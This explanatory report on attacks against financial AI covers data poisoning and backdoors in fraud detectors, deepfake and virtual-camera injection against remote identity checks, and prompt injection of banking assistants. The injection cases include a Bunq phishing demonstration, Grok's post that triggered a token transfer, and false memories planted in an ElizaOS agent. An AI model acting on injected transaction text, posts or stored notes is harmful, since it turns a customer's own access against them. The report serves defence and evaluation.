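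| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €36,243 | 92% |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €151,071 | 76% |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €4,330 | 98% |
| SVM | €349,876 | 57% | €30,637 | 96% |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | 71% | €0 | 100% |

The random forest eventually protected 91% of the victims, but often too late to prevent a loss, as the median theft it caught took place ten days into the attack. Knowing the detector's features and retraining schedule did not consistently help the thief, who took at most €388,342 with that knowledge. With full knowledge, the thief was never caught and took between €213,026 and €1,029,231.

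The simulation favours the thief because customers never report missing money. Both sets of transfers also came from the same bank, so the surrogate learned from unusually relevant data. But the detectors wrongly flagged between 4% and 9% of genuine transfers, and a bank that could not tolerate so many false alarms would probably miss more of the thefts.

It is unclear how much of the loss was due to poisoned weights. The published poisoning rates imply that only about 55 to 113 of the 475,767 transfers in the bank's data came from the thief in a black-box attack. But all six detectors also used features such as the number of transfers to the same payee in the past 30 days. The first successful theft changed these features immediately. None of the study's four experiments tested the same attack on a detector that never retrained, which would have separated the two effects.

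Weekly and two-weekly retraining gave similar results in most tests. The main exception was the neural network when the thief had full knowledge, where losses reached up to €913,697 with weekly retraining and at most €555,422 with two-weekly retraining. This difference can't be attributed to retraining frequency alone, because the thief increased the thefts after each retraining and so had more chances to increase them under the weekly schedule.

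Lunghi and colleagues stressed the large number of genuine payments, which is a good reason to doubt that a few thieves could shift the weights of a large bank's model. This volume protects customer profiles much less, because each profile contains only one customer's payments.

The defence in the table is a form of adversarial training. Before each retraining, the bank picks genuine transfers at random, keeps their amounts and times, and replaces details that a thief would find hard to copy, such as the payee and the internet connection. If a preliminary model classifies an altered transfer as genuine, the bank adds it to the training data, labelled as fraud.

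The defence greatly reduced most of the losses, but false alarms rose by between 13% and 83%, depending on the detector. In one test of the combined system, the thief stole 32% more with the defence than without it. The defence worked mainly by catching the first theft from an account. When thefts from the SVM-protected accounts got through, the amount stolen grew by an average of 204% a week, compared with 105% without the defence. The method also requires clean initial data and some knowledge of the thief's likely behaviour.

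### What two later theses add

Two master's theses from the same university extended this work. *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Ventura, academic year 2021–22) gave the thief a stronger surrogate model and more control over details such as the payee account. It tested eight detectors, with 15 victims per attack.

In one black-box test with weekly retraining and a cautious strategy, the thief took €1.66 million from customers who mostly made domestic transfers, and the random forest detected none of the fraud. The thief took only €51,326 from customers who mostly sent money abroad. In the same test, the SVM and logistic regression accepted no foreign frauds.

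Ventura also compared larger transfers with more frequent ones. When the thief had partial knowledge of an XGBoost detector, increasing only the amounts brought in €1.58 million from domestic customers, while increasing only the number of transfers brought in €1.17 million. This comparison is more useful than the totals, which are sometimes unrealistically large. One white-box attack took €45.5 million from domestic customers, or about €3 million per victim even if the money came from all 15. Account balances and transfer limits would prevent most real thieves from taking that much.

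The following year, Biarese's *AdvBench* compared nine attack algorithms against five detectors that retrained every two weeks. Some algorithms needed only the surrogate's decisions. Others calculated which changes would lower the surrogate's score fastest, so they needed a neural network as the surrogate. That network rejected so many candidate transfers that the thief sent fewer. In the greedy black-box attack on XGBoost, the algorithms that needed a neural network stole €0.16 million to €1.07 million, while the others stole €2.4 million to €3.8 million. But the bank caught transfers from the neural-network group less often.

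The ranking of detectors also changed from the earlier study, in which the random forest had been much safer than the neural network. Using the greedy black-box strategy, Biarese's version of the original Milan attack took €3.77 million when the detector was a random forest and €158,959 when it was a neural network. The experiments used different detectors and settings, so a bank should test its own system rather than choose a type of model from these results.

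### Labels, backdoors and linked accounts

An attacker who can edit the training data can weaken a fraud model without stealing anything first. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a test on insurance claims in which poisoning reduced the share of frauds that a model caught from 88% to 47%. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey of AI in finance, attributes this fall to flipping 5% of the labels. Random flips can be especially harmful when fraud is rare. In a set of 10,000 claims with 100 frauds, randomly flipping 5% of the labels would typically mark 495 honest claims as fraud and leave 95 real frauds correctly labeled.

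Damage on that scale should be easy to notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model works normally unless the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. In a payment model, the trigger might be an unusual combination of merchant type, amount and time that makes the model treat a fraudulent payment as genuine.

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a method for planting backdoors in models that use both numbers and categories. The attacker converts each category to a number based on how common it is, then trains a model and finds records that it comes close to putting in the desired class. The attacker uses these records to compute one small set of changes, which serves as the trigger. The attacker then applies the trigger to some of the training records, gives them the desired label, and converts the numbers back into categories.

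The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time across five public datasets and four types of model, including XGBoost. It also worked on Google's commercial Vertex AI service. Two of the four specialised defences tested never detected it, and the other two failed in more than three quarters of cases. However, the attacker needs full access to the training data and the ability to change labels, so the results apply mainly to insiders and intruders rather than card thieves.

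Some newer models can be poisoned without retraining. A tabular foundation model uses a set of labelled examples, supplied each time it makes predictions, to classify new records. Nassiri and colleagues tested two such models on network-intrusion data. They added a trigger to 10 of the 2,000 examples and labelled those examples as harmless. One model then classified 96% of the attacks that carried the trigger as harmless, and the other nearly 100%. The trigger set some features to 10 standard deviations above the mean, so a simple range check might have caught it.

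The same study found that an attacker who could only choose among genuine, correctly labelled examples did no consistent damage, even when choosing 20% of them. This suggests that a bank using such a model should protect the labels and contents of its examples first, and worry less about which genuine records it includes.

Models that process payments as a sequence can also contain backdoors. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes ways to hide them by changing a model's weights or structure. An attacker would need access to the model itself.

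Graph models, which classify accounts partly by their links to others, are more exposed to outsiders. Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated gangs that add sham members to make the whole group look innocent. Their program chose the new members' characteristics and links together. It worked better than earlier attacks when tested on five real networks drawn from data on spam reviews, fake news and medical-insurance fraud. A payment gang could try something similar with sham accounts, but each account would have to pass an identity check and make believable payments. Like profile poisoning, this attack changes the model's input data, not its weights.

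### Has anyone poisoned a live payment model?

None of these studies documents a confirmed case at a bank, card network or payment firm. The Milan researchers used real transfers but simulated the attacks. Some vendors describe criminals gradually training a bank's model to accept their transactions as legitimate. These accounts are best treated as hypothetical unless they identify an incident.

A real case could easily stay hidden because it would look to the bank like ordinary missed fraud. To show that poisoned weights were responsible, the bank would have to retrain the model without the suspect payments and compare the results, and few banks would have much reason to publish what they found.

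### Protecting the training data

Removing suspicious records before training may not stop a thief who imitates customers, because few of the thief's records look unusual. Paladini and colleagues tested two such filters. In the black-box attacks, average losses ranged from 19% lower to 46% higher than without a filter. The researchers attributed this mainly to the random choice of victims. Filtering can also fail for language models. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) created poisoned text that survived 11 defences applied to the training data.

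Recording the source of each payment and label, and who changed it, is a better defence against insiders. It would help investigators find a batch of altered labels and remove everything that came from a compromised account. But these records do little to expose an unreported theft, because the payment did come through the customer's account.

A bank can address that problem by training only on payments that are at least 90 days old, which gives customers time to report many of the thefts. But the model then learns nothing from the last three months of fraud. The Milan detectors instead gave recent payments more weight, with a six-month-old payment counting only 37% as much as a new one. This helps a model keep up with customers' habits, but it also gives newly poisoned data more influence.

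As a compromise, the bank can add confirmed frauds immediately and wait before labelling other payments as genuine. It then has to correct for the shortage of recent genuine examples, or the model might learn to treat anything new as suspicious.

Profiles need their own protection. In the £40 example, a bank could use the median (the middle payment) instead of the mean. If the original payments were spread fairly evenly around £40, the ten thefts would raise the median only to about £45. Leaving out the largest payments would have a similar effect. Either method would also adapt more slowly when an honest customer starts paying rent or buys furniture for a new home, so the bank might block more genuine payments.

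Before releasing a retrained model, a bank can test it on a holdout set, carefully checked payments kept out of training. This would probably reveal a collapse like the one in the insurance test. It could easily miss an attack that affects only 30 customers, or a backdoor, because the holdout set is unlikely to contain the trigger. Comparing the old and new models' risk scores on recent payments could help find smaller changes, especially where the scores for a particular account or merchant have fallen sharply.

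If a model is poisoned, the bank can return to an earlier one, provided it kept a copy from before the poisoning began. The older model will be worse at catching recent types of fraud, so the bank may need temporary rules or more manual reviews while it retrains. It must also remove the fraudulent payments from customers' histories, or the restored model will still use poisoned profiles.

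## Deceiving automated identity checks

To open sham accounts for receiving stolen money or feeding misleading payments to a fraud model, a criminal must pass an identity check, which many banks now carry out through the customer's phone. Institutions report that AI has made their know-your-customer checks faster and more accurate, according to the Financial Stability Board. But, as with fraud models, such gains are weak evidence of how well the checks resist deliberate deception.

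### How a remote check works

An applicant for a bank account first photographs a passport or identity card. Software reads the name and number and looks for signs of forgery. The applicant then takes a selfie or a short video, and a face-matching model measures how closely the face resembles the portrait on the document. A liveness test checks whether a living person is in front of the camera. Passive tests only analyse the footage, while active tests require the person to do something, such as turn their head. Finally, a risk model combines these results with details such as the device and its location, and the bank opens the account, refuses it or passes the case to staff. Some banks repeat the selfie steps before approving an unusual payment.

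*Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) reduces the two face tests to a simple rule. If x is the portrait on the document, s is the selfie and V is the video, the system accepts the applicant when

FV(x, s) = Verified and LD(V) = Detected

where FV is the face match and LD is the liveness test. An attacker who has the victim's portrait can generate a video that looks like the victim but moves as the attacker moves. The face match passes because the face resembles the portrait, and the liveness test passes because the movements are those of a living person.

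### Fooling the camera or bypassing it

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen. The camera works normally, so it also records screen glare or the flatness of the paper, which liveness models learn to recognise.

In an injection attack, the attacker feeds a false video stream directly into the system, bypassing the physical camera. Prompt injection is an unrelated attack on language models. The usual tool for injecting video is a virtual camera, a program that other software treats as a real camera. A specialist from the test laboratory CLR Labs explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that attackers have an incentive to use this method because good liveness tests easily detect a screen held up to the lens.

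A liveness model alone cannot stop injection because it analyses only the video, and an injected video could be identical to one recorded by a camera. In practice, fakes still contain errors, so a model can catch many of them, but only while it can detect the errors that current tools make. Asking the user to follow random instructions stops a pre-recorded video but not a live face swap, which copies the attacker's movements onto the victim's face. The bank therefore also needs evidence of where the video came from. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a separate check for this purpose that uses no visual cues.

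Police in Jiaozhou, in eastern China, broke up a group that used injection, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Netizens Face Escalating Cyber Threats as Fraudsters Deploy AI Face-Swapping* (2026). The group bought names, identity numbers and photographs for less than $2 a person, and used AI to make the faces blink and turn. It then fed the videos through virtual cameras and allegedly registered and sold more than 80,000 accounts on social media and video apps. These apps' checks may be weaker than a bank's.

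### Two error rates and a worked example

Testers report two error rates. The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks the system accepts. The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it rejects. Averaging the APCER across types of attack can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a system stops every printed photograph but accepts one mask in five. If testers use equal numbers of each, its average APCER is 10%, but attackers will soon switch to masks. *Optimizing DINOv2 with Registers for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) therefore uses the APCER for the most successful type of attack.

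The US Department of Homeland Security tested 18 liveness systems in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally. The table takes the rates for three of these systems from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* and applies them to an imaginary bank that receives 100,000 applications, 1,000 of which are attacks.

| System | APCER | BPCER | Attacks accepted | Genuine applicants rejected |
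|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% | 17 | Under 495 |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% | 33 | 4,752 |
| Unnamed system (active) | 0% | About 6% | 0 | About 5,940 |

An APCER of 1.7% would be excellent if each attempt were expensive. But at $2 per stolen identity, the Jiaozhou price, an attacker would spend only about $118 on identities for each success. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

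1 − (1 − 0.017)ⁿ

This passes 50% at 41 attempts and reaches about 97% at 200. Automation makes that many attempts realistic. In June 2026, Israeli police arrested a 20-year-old on suspicion of using AI agents to impersonate dozens of people and open bank accounts, according to Israel National News' *20-year-old man suspected of stealing dozens of identities using AI agents* (2026).

The example leaves out the document check and the face match, which the attacker must also pass. A bank can make repeated attempts harder by blocking a device after a few failures. But attackers who find a method that works can repeat it, so their success rate may rise well above the laboratory figure. Even the 0% figure is uncertain, because if all 300 attacks in a laboratory test failed, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%.

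### What independent tests have found

Only one of the 12 passive systems in the American test met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, compared with three of the six active ones. Document checks did worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of seven systems accepted too many fraudulent documents. One rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of fraudulent ones. Face matching did best, and 10 of 16 systems met the minimum standards.

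The liveness results cover only presentation attacks. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil et al., 2026) tested live injected video. Six volunteers completed 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks. In each attack, a face-swap program replaced the volunteer's face and a virtual camera delivered the altered video. The defence, which combined a deepfake detector with random instructions, accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8%) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1%).

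The instructions helped because face-swap programs struggle with unusual angles and partly hidden faces. The researchers measured detection with AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine example, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector's AUC rose from 0.878 while the volunteers held still to 0.988 across the movements that followed. But asking people to cover part of their face made one of the two programs harder to detect, possibly because it had a setting that keeps hands in front of the false face. The researchers excluded sessions that ran out of time, and six people are too few to establish error rates for a bank's customers.

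Deepfake detectors often do much worse outside the laboratory. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested free and commercial detectors on suspicious media that people had flagged during 2024. The table compares one free detector for each medium with the best commercial product.

| Medium | Free detector | AUC on original test data | AUC on 2024 material | Accuracy of best commercial product |
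|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | GenConViT | 0.96 | 0.63 | 78% |
| Audio | AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 89% |
| Images | UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 | 82% |

Part of the drop came from poor settings. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that retraining one of the simple detectors with better settings raised that approach's accuracy on the images by 18 percentage points, to 81%. The images also differ from bank selfies, since many came from social media and people had flagged them because they were hard to judge. A bank can control the framing and ask for another photograph.

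But image quality also affects how well banks can detect deepfakes. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that ordinary JPEG compression could significantly weaken detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 0.6.

Commercial detectors of fake images vary widely in accuracy. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult. The best caught 99% of the fakes it judged but also flagged 3 of the 21 real images. Three others flagged no real images but missed between 65% and 75% of the fakes. One of these, TruthScan, ranked fakes above real images quite well (AUC 0.923) but missed most of them because its default threshold was too high. A bank that buys a detector should therefore set the threshold using its own applicants' images. Speed is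 another constraint, as average response times ranged from 0.2 to 22 seconds.

### Accounts opened with altered faces

A court heard that a Dutch man opened 46 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO in other people's names, according to DutchNews' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). He altered images of his own face to pass the selfie check. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam.

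According to iProov (2026), which sells face checks, bank staff uncovered the rest of the fraud after noticing an application in which the document showed a woman but the selfie still looked like a man. In June 2026 the Dutch outlet RTL Z reported a prison sentence of two and a half years for a deepfake fraudster with nearly 50 accounts, evidently the same man (van Dijke, 2026, *2,5 jaar cel voor deepfake-oplichter, maakte bijna 50 bankrekeningen aan*). His 46 successes are not enough to calculate an error rate without the number of applications that the bank refused.

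Spanish police arrested a man who allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people in live video checks. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes a custom lighting rig that imitated the security features of real documents. The suspect also had more than 320 phone lines across 24 devices, which suggests how an attacker might get around per-device limits. His face-changing software failed for a moment and showed the camera his real face. As the software improves, banks will be less able to count on such failures.

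### Voice checks

Some banks identify telephone customers by comparing their speech with a stored voiceprint, a numerical summary of the voice. An attacker can play cloned speech directly into the call. This attack resembles video injection, but the bank has even less control over the equipment.

The 89% accuracy of the best commercial audio detector in the 2024 tests is probably an overestimate. When Chandra and colleagues could not trace a recording, they labelled it fake only if it had audible signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Background music, which a caller could easily add, reduced the accuracy of retrained free detectors by about 18%. A bank can reasonably treat a matching voice as weak evidence and ask the customer to confirm the payment in its app.

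Much voice fraud involves no automated check. *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a scheme in which fraudsters allegedly used cloned voices and faces to pose as executives and lawyers.

### Test standards

Separate documents cover the two kinds of attack, and the work on injection is much newer.

| Document | What it covers | Status |
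|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Testing and reporting for presentation attacks | International standard, 2023 edition |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Testing for injection attacks | European technical specification, published November 2024 |
| ISO/IEC 25456 | Testing for injection attacks | Working draft in mid-2026, with publication planned for 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 26655 | Testing and reporting for biometric deepfake detection | Approved project, not yet published |

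A product can therefore pass a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 without anyone trying to inject a video. The European specification fills part of this gap. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that the European standards body ETSI now requires independent testing against this specification for identity checks by trust services, such as firms that issue digital certificates. The laboratory iBeta began offering such tests in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

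At least one product, iProov's liveness test, has passed at the "High" level. Ingenium, an accredited laboratory, assessed it, according to SecurityBrief US's *iProov tech earns top rating for injection attack defence* (2026). iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports no successful injections in 40 days of testing and a false rejection rate of 1.3%. These results are encouraging, but new attack tools may appear after the test. The specification also excludes evaluation of cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips, according to its Swedish edition, SIS's *Detektering av attack med biometrisk datainjektion* (2026). A bank that relies on these chips needs to test them separately.

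### Remedies that do not depend on spotting fakes

Many passports and identity cards contain a chip that stores the owner's portrait and a digital signature from the issuing government. A phone can read the chip and check the signature, which is far harder to forge than a printed page. Reading the chip also requires the physical document, so this check would probably have stopped the ABN AMRO fraudster in cases where he had only a copy. The check does not show that the person holding the document is its owner.

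Signed capture addresses injection more directly. The bank sends the phone a random number, and a protected component signs it together with the new image, using a key that never leaves the device. The bank then verifies the signature. An ordinary virtual camera has no such key, and the random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old image. Attackers could still point a genuine camera at a screen, so the bank would still need a liveness test, but this is the kind of attack that liveness tests handle best.

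A related scheme, Content Credentials, attaches signed information about a file's origin to images and video. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that such schemes depend on voluntary adoption and offer no protection against unmarked files. A bank, however, can refuse unsigned selfies, although this would exclude customers whose phones cannot sign them.

Motion sensors can provide weaker evidence on existing phones. A phone in someone's hand moves slightly during a selfie, whereas one on a stand is unusually still. Software that imitates a phone may produce no motion data. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* tested this idea with controlled imitations of attacks, not a full evaluation under the European specification. An attacker who controls the device might also be able to fake the sensor readings.

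A digital identity wallet can remove the need for a selfie in most account applications. The user proves their identity once to a trusted issuer, which places a signed credential on their phone. When the user later opens an account, the wallet sends the necessary details and proves that it holds the matching key, so there is no video for an attacker to replace. The first check becomes a more valuable target, because many services may accept the resulting credential. The Spanish suspect was allegedly attacking such a check at a company that issues digital certificates for online identification and legally recognised signatures.

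## Hijacking AI assistants that can reach accounts and wallets

Many banks give account holders an AI assistant that can look up payments and, in some cases, make them. An attacker who can influence the assistant doesn't need to pass the identity check for opening an account, because the assistant already has the customer's access. The usual method is prompt injection, which often requires only a way to get text into the model's input.

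### Why a language model can mistake data for instructions

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant what they spent this week. Software around the language model combines the bank's standing instructions, the customer's question and the relevant transactions into one sequence of text. The model generates its answer from the whole sequence, a word or part of a word at a time.

The software can put markers between the parts, and developers train models to prioritize the bank's instructions over anything in the transactions. But this priority is a learned tendency, and it can fail in the same way as a fraud model's score. The model may act on a transaction description that is worded like an order.

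Databases once had a similar weakness, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, because a model must interpret a description to summarise it, and that interpretation can also change what the model does next.

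Prompt injection is direct when the attacker types malicious instructions into the assistant, and indirect when the instructions are in material the model reads while working. The indirect form is more dangerous for banks because the person using the assistant is an honest customer with a genuine login.

The harm depends on what else the assistant can do. The software developer Simon Willison argued in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that attackers can steal data when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) broadens the first property to include control of sensitive systems, and the third to include the ability to change something, such as an account balance. It advises against running an agent with all three properties without human supervision. Meta's version suits payments better,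 since a thief who can make an agent send money may not need to see any private data.

### Text that arrives with a payment

Payment systems carry a lot of text written by strangers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) lists transaction descriptions, payment references, merchant details, support messages and uploaded documents among the fields an assistant may retrieve. The designers of these fields never expected the text to reach software that might follow instructions in it.

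| Channel | Who writes the text | When a model might read it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer description | Anyone who sends the customer money | The customer asks about recent payments |
| Merchant name | The merchant, when it registers to take cards | The customer asks about a purchase |
| Invoice | A supplier, or someone posing as one | An assistant extracts the amount and payee |
| Support ticket | Any customer | A staff assistant sorts or answers it |

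A standard euro transfer has room for 140 characters of free text, enough for a short instruction. A merchant name is usually shorter, but it appears in the transaction history of everyone who buys from that merchant. Support tickets may be the most valuable channel to an attacker, because an assistant used by bank staff can often look up many customers. Invoices are hard to protect because the assistant has to use some of the information in them, including the account to pay.

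These channels are also cheap. Sending €0.02 to each of 10,000 customers would cost an attacker €200. If the injected text worked on only 1% of them, that would be 100 customers at €2 each. A bank might notice 10,000 tiny transfers from one account, so the attacker would probably need to spread them over several accounts.

### Bunq: a bank's assistant as a phishing channel

Vissers and Van hamme work for the security firm Blue41, which tested the assistant at Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a test target a €0.02 transfer with an instruction in its description. When the target opened the app and asked the assistant to show recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the transfer along with the others, and the model followed the instruction.

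The result was a phishing message made to look like a request from the bank to log in again. It appeared inside Bunq's own app and could mention the customer's real transactions, which would make it far more convincing than an email from a stranger.

This attack relied almost entirely on the AI component. The testers used no malware or stolen password and had no access to the customer's device. The assistant did not move any money, so a real attacker would still have needed the customer to believe the message and hand over a password or approve something. An assistant can therefore contribute to a theft even if it cannot make payments, because the customer can.

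This was a controlled demonstration, and the firm that published it sells protection for AI assistants. Vissers and Van hamme give no success rate over repeated attempts, so the test shows that the attack was possible but not how reliable it was.

### Grok and Bankr: a public post that moved tokens

The next case involved real money. Bankr, a trading agent on the social network X, creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every account it interacts with, and it had created one for Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026), xAI held no administrator keys to Grok's wallet, and anyone who could influence Grok's posts could effectively control it.

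In May 2026 an X user sent the wallet an NFT, a unique digital token, which worked as a Bankr membership card and removed the normal limits on the wallet's transfers. The user then asked Grok to translate a Morse code message. Grok posted the translation, which was an order to send 3 billion tokens of DRB, a small cryptocurrency, to a particular address. Bankr's bot treated the post as a valid command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

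Rivera Campos values them at $150,000 to $174,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary on the organisation's incident monitor, gives $150,000 to $200,000. The user returned about 80% after being identified by holders of the token. On Rivera Campos's figures, that left a loss of roughly $30,000 to $35,000.

Grok only gave an accurate translation of a message, as a user had asked. Morse code helped the attacker because a filter looking for payment instructions would find only dots and dashes. The more serious mistake was in the connection between the two systems, which treated anything Grok posted in public as authorisation to spend. A more cautious chatbot might have refused this translation, but anyone who found another way to make it post the same words could still have spent from the wallet.

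The OECD summary attributes the theft to how the AI interpreted the message rather than to a flaw in the blockchain code. It also mentions weaknesses in the wallet's permissions, which mattered at least as much. A stranger could raise the wallet's spending limit by sending it a gift, and no person had to approve the transfer. The attacker needed no malware or stolen password.

### Binance: an internal tool in a much larger theft

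On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. On 3 November, Binance published a report, which Muncaster (2026) quotes at length in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*. In the report, Binance calls three employees Engineers A, B and C.

| Date | What the attackers did | What they relied on |
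|---|---|---|
| June | Infected the computer of Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets | A malicious search advertisement and a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software |
| September | Infected Engineer B's computer | A fake job interview with a coding assignment that contained malware |
| 20 October | Reached the computers of Engineers A and C | An internal AI tool, which they used from Engineer B's computer |
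| After reaching A's computer | Found a token that allowed its holder to deploy software | A powerful credential stored on a laptop |
| 29 October | Logged on to C's computer, deployed a program and started the theft | Credentials stolen from A and the permission to deploy |

Binance had noticed the June infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who his colleagues were. On the day of the theft, they removed 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five internet-connected wallets within four minutes. AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) reports that unauthorised transfers continued for nearly four hours and that Binance's response led to the freezing of about $2.85 billion.

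The AI tool therefore helped the attackers move from one engineer's computer to two others. The token and the stolen credentials then gave them a way to the wallets. Constantin (2026) merges these steps in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, saying that the attackers used the tool to take control of the wallets.

Muncaster does not explain how they used the tool, which matters for deciding what to fix. If the tool let one engineer run programs on a colleague's computer, they may simply have given it orders as Engineer B. In that case nobody deceived the model, and a conventional administration tool with the same permissions would have been just as dangerous. Alternatively, they may have planted text or code that the tool later processed on behalf of the other engineers, which would be indirect prompt injection. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls,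 which suggests it found the permissions inadequate but is consistent with either explanation.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new element of the attack was the victim having an AI tool, not the attacker having one. The other steps used a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model," Segal said. He also called it the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a company's own AI tools.

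Others emphasized different problems. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Muncaster that the main lesson was about what employees can download and run on a work laptop, although he conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest to lock down. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, blamed "vibe coding", the practice of writing software by describing it to an AI. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* gives this some support, reporting that Engineer A was looking for an AI coding tool when he downloaded the tampered software. But an advertisement for any popular program could have caught him too.

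Some commentators worried more about attackers using AI. The South Korean lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026), in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까*, thought the attackers had probably used AI hacking tools, because the exchange was so well defended. Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, expected AI to make such attacks much stronger. Both wrote before Binance published its report, which describes techniques that the attackers could have used without AI of their own.

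Segal's reading best fits the published sequence of events, as long as "new" is not taken to mean "decisive". The attackers spent months on ordinary deception before they turned to the AI tool, and they still needed the deployment token afterwards. It is unclear whether they could have reached the other two computers without the tool.

### Planting false memories

In the Bunq and Grok cases, the injected text took effect as soon as a model processed it. Agents with a memory allow a slower attack. These agents save notes from earlier conversations in a database, and their software adds the relevant ones to the model's input when a new request arrives. An attacker who gets a false note into the database can affect requests that other people make much later.

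Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such an attack in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, using ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that hold cryptocurrency and talk to users on several platforms. The attacker posted a message on Discord that made the agent store a false instruction about where to send funds. When a user later made a legitimate transfer request on X, the agent retrieved the instruction and sent the money to the attacker's address.

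The attack worked across platforms because the agent kept one memory for all of them. As with a poisoned payment profile, replacing the model would not help if the new model used the same stored data.

The researchers also built a set of more than 150 blockchain tasks, such as transfers and trades, with over 500 attack cases. Warnings in the model's instructions did not give enough protection once the attacker had corrupted the stored history. A false memory looks like part of the agent's own record, which the model would ordinarily rely on. Further training substantially reduced successful attacks and kept the model useful on single-step tasks.

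An operator can limit the damage by keeping a separate memory for each user and recording where each note came from. Payment details should not come from conversational memory. An agent can instead look up a saved payee in an ordinary database that only the account holder can change.

### Training and filtering

The simplest defence is to make the model better at ignoring injected text, or to add a second model that looks for it. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) reports that attacks on a version of Anthropic's Claude model that operates a web browser succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, in its own browser tests.

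These figures depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules) in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

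A bank should therefore treat a filter as a way to reduce the number of attacks that get through. It is a poor final barrier for a payment system, particularly if the attacker can test many versions of a message for two cents each.

### Giving the assistant less power

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions its task requires. Lee recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to write a message from permission to send it. An assistant that summarises spending does not need access to the transfer function. Without that access, an injected order to pay someone would fail even if the model tried to follow it.

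The benchmark AgentDojo tests agents on 97 everyday tasks, in settings that include banking, with injected text in the material they read. In the original 2024 study, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that chose the necessary tools from the user's request before the agent saw any untrusted text. It reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o from about half of attempts to about 7%.

However, in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. An assistant paying an invoice, for example, needs the transfer function, and an attacker needs only to change the payee. Least privilege therefore protects assistants that only look things up better than it protects those that make payments.

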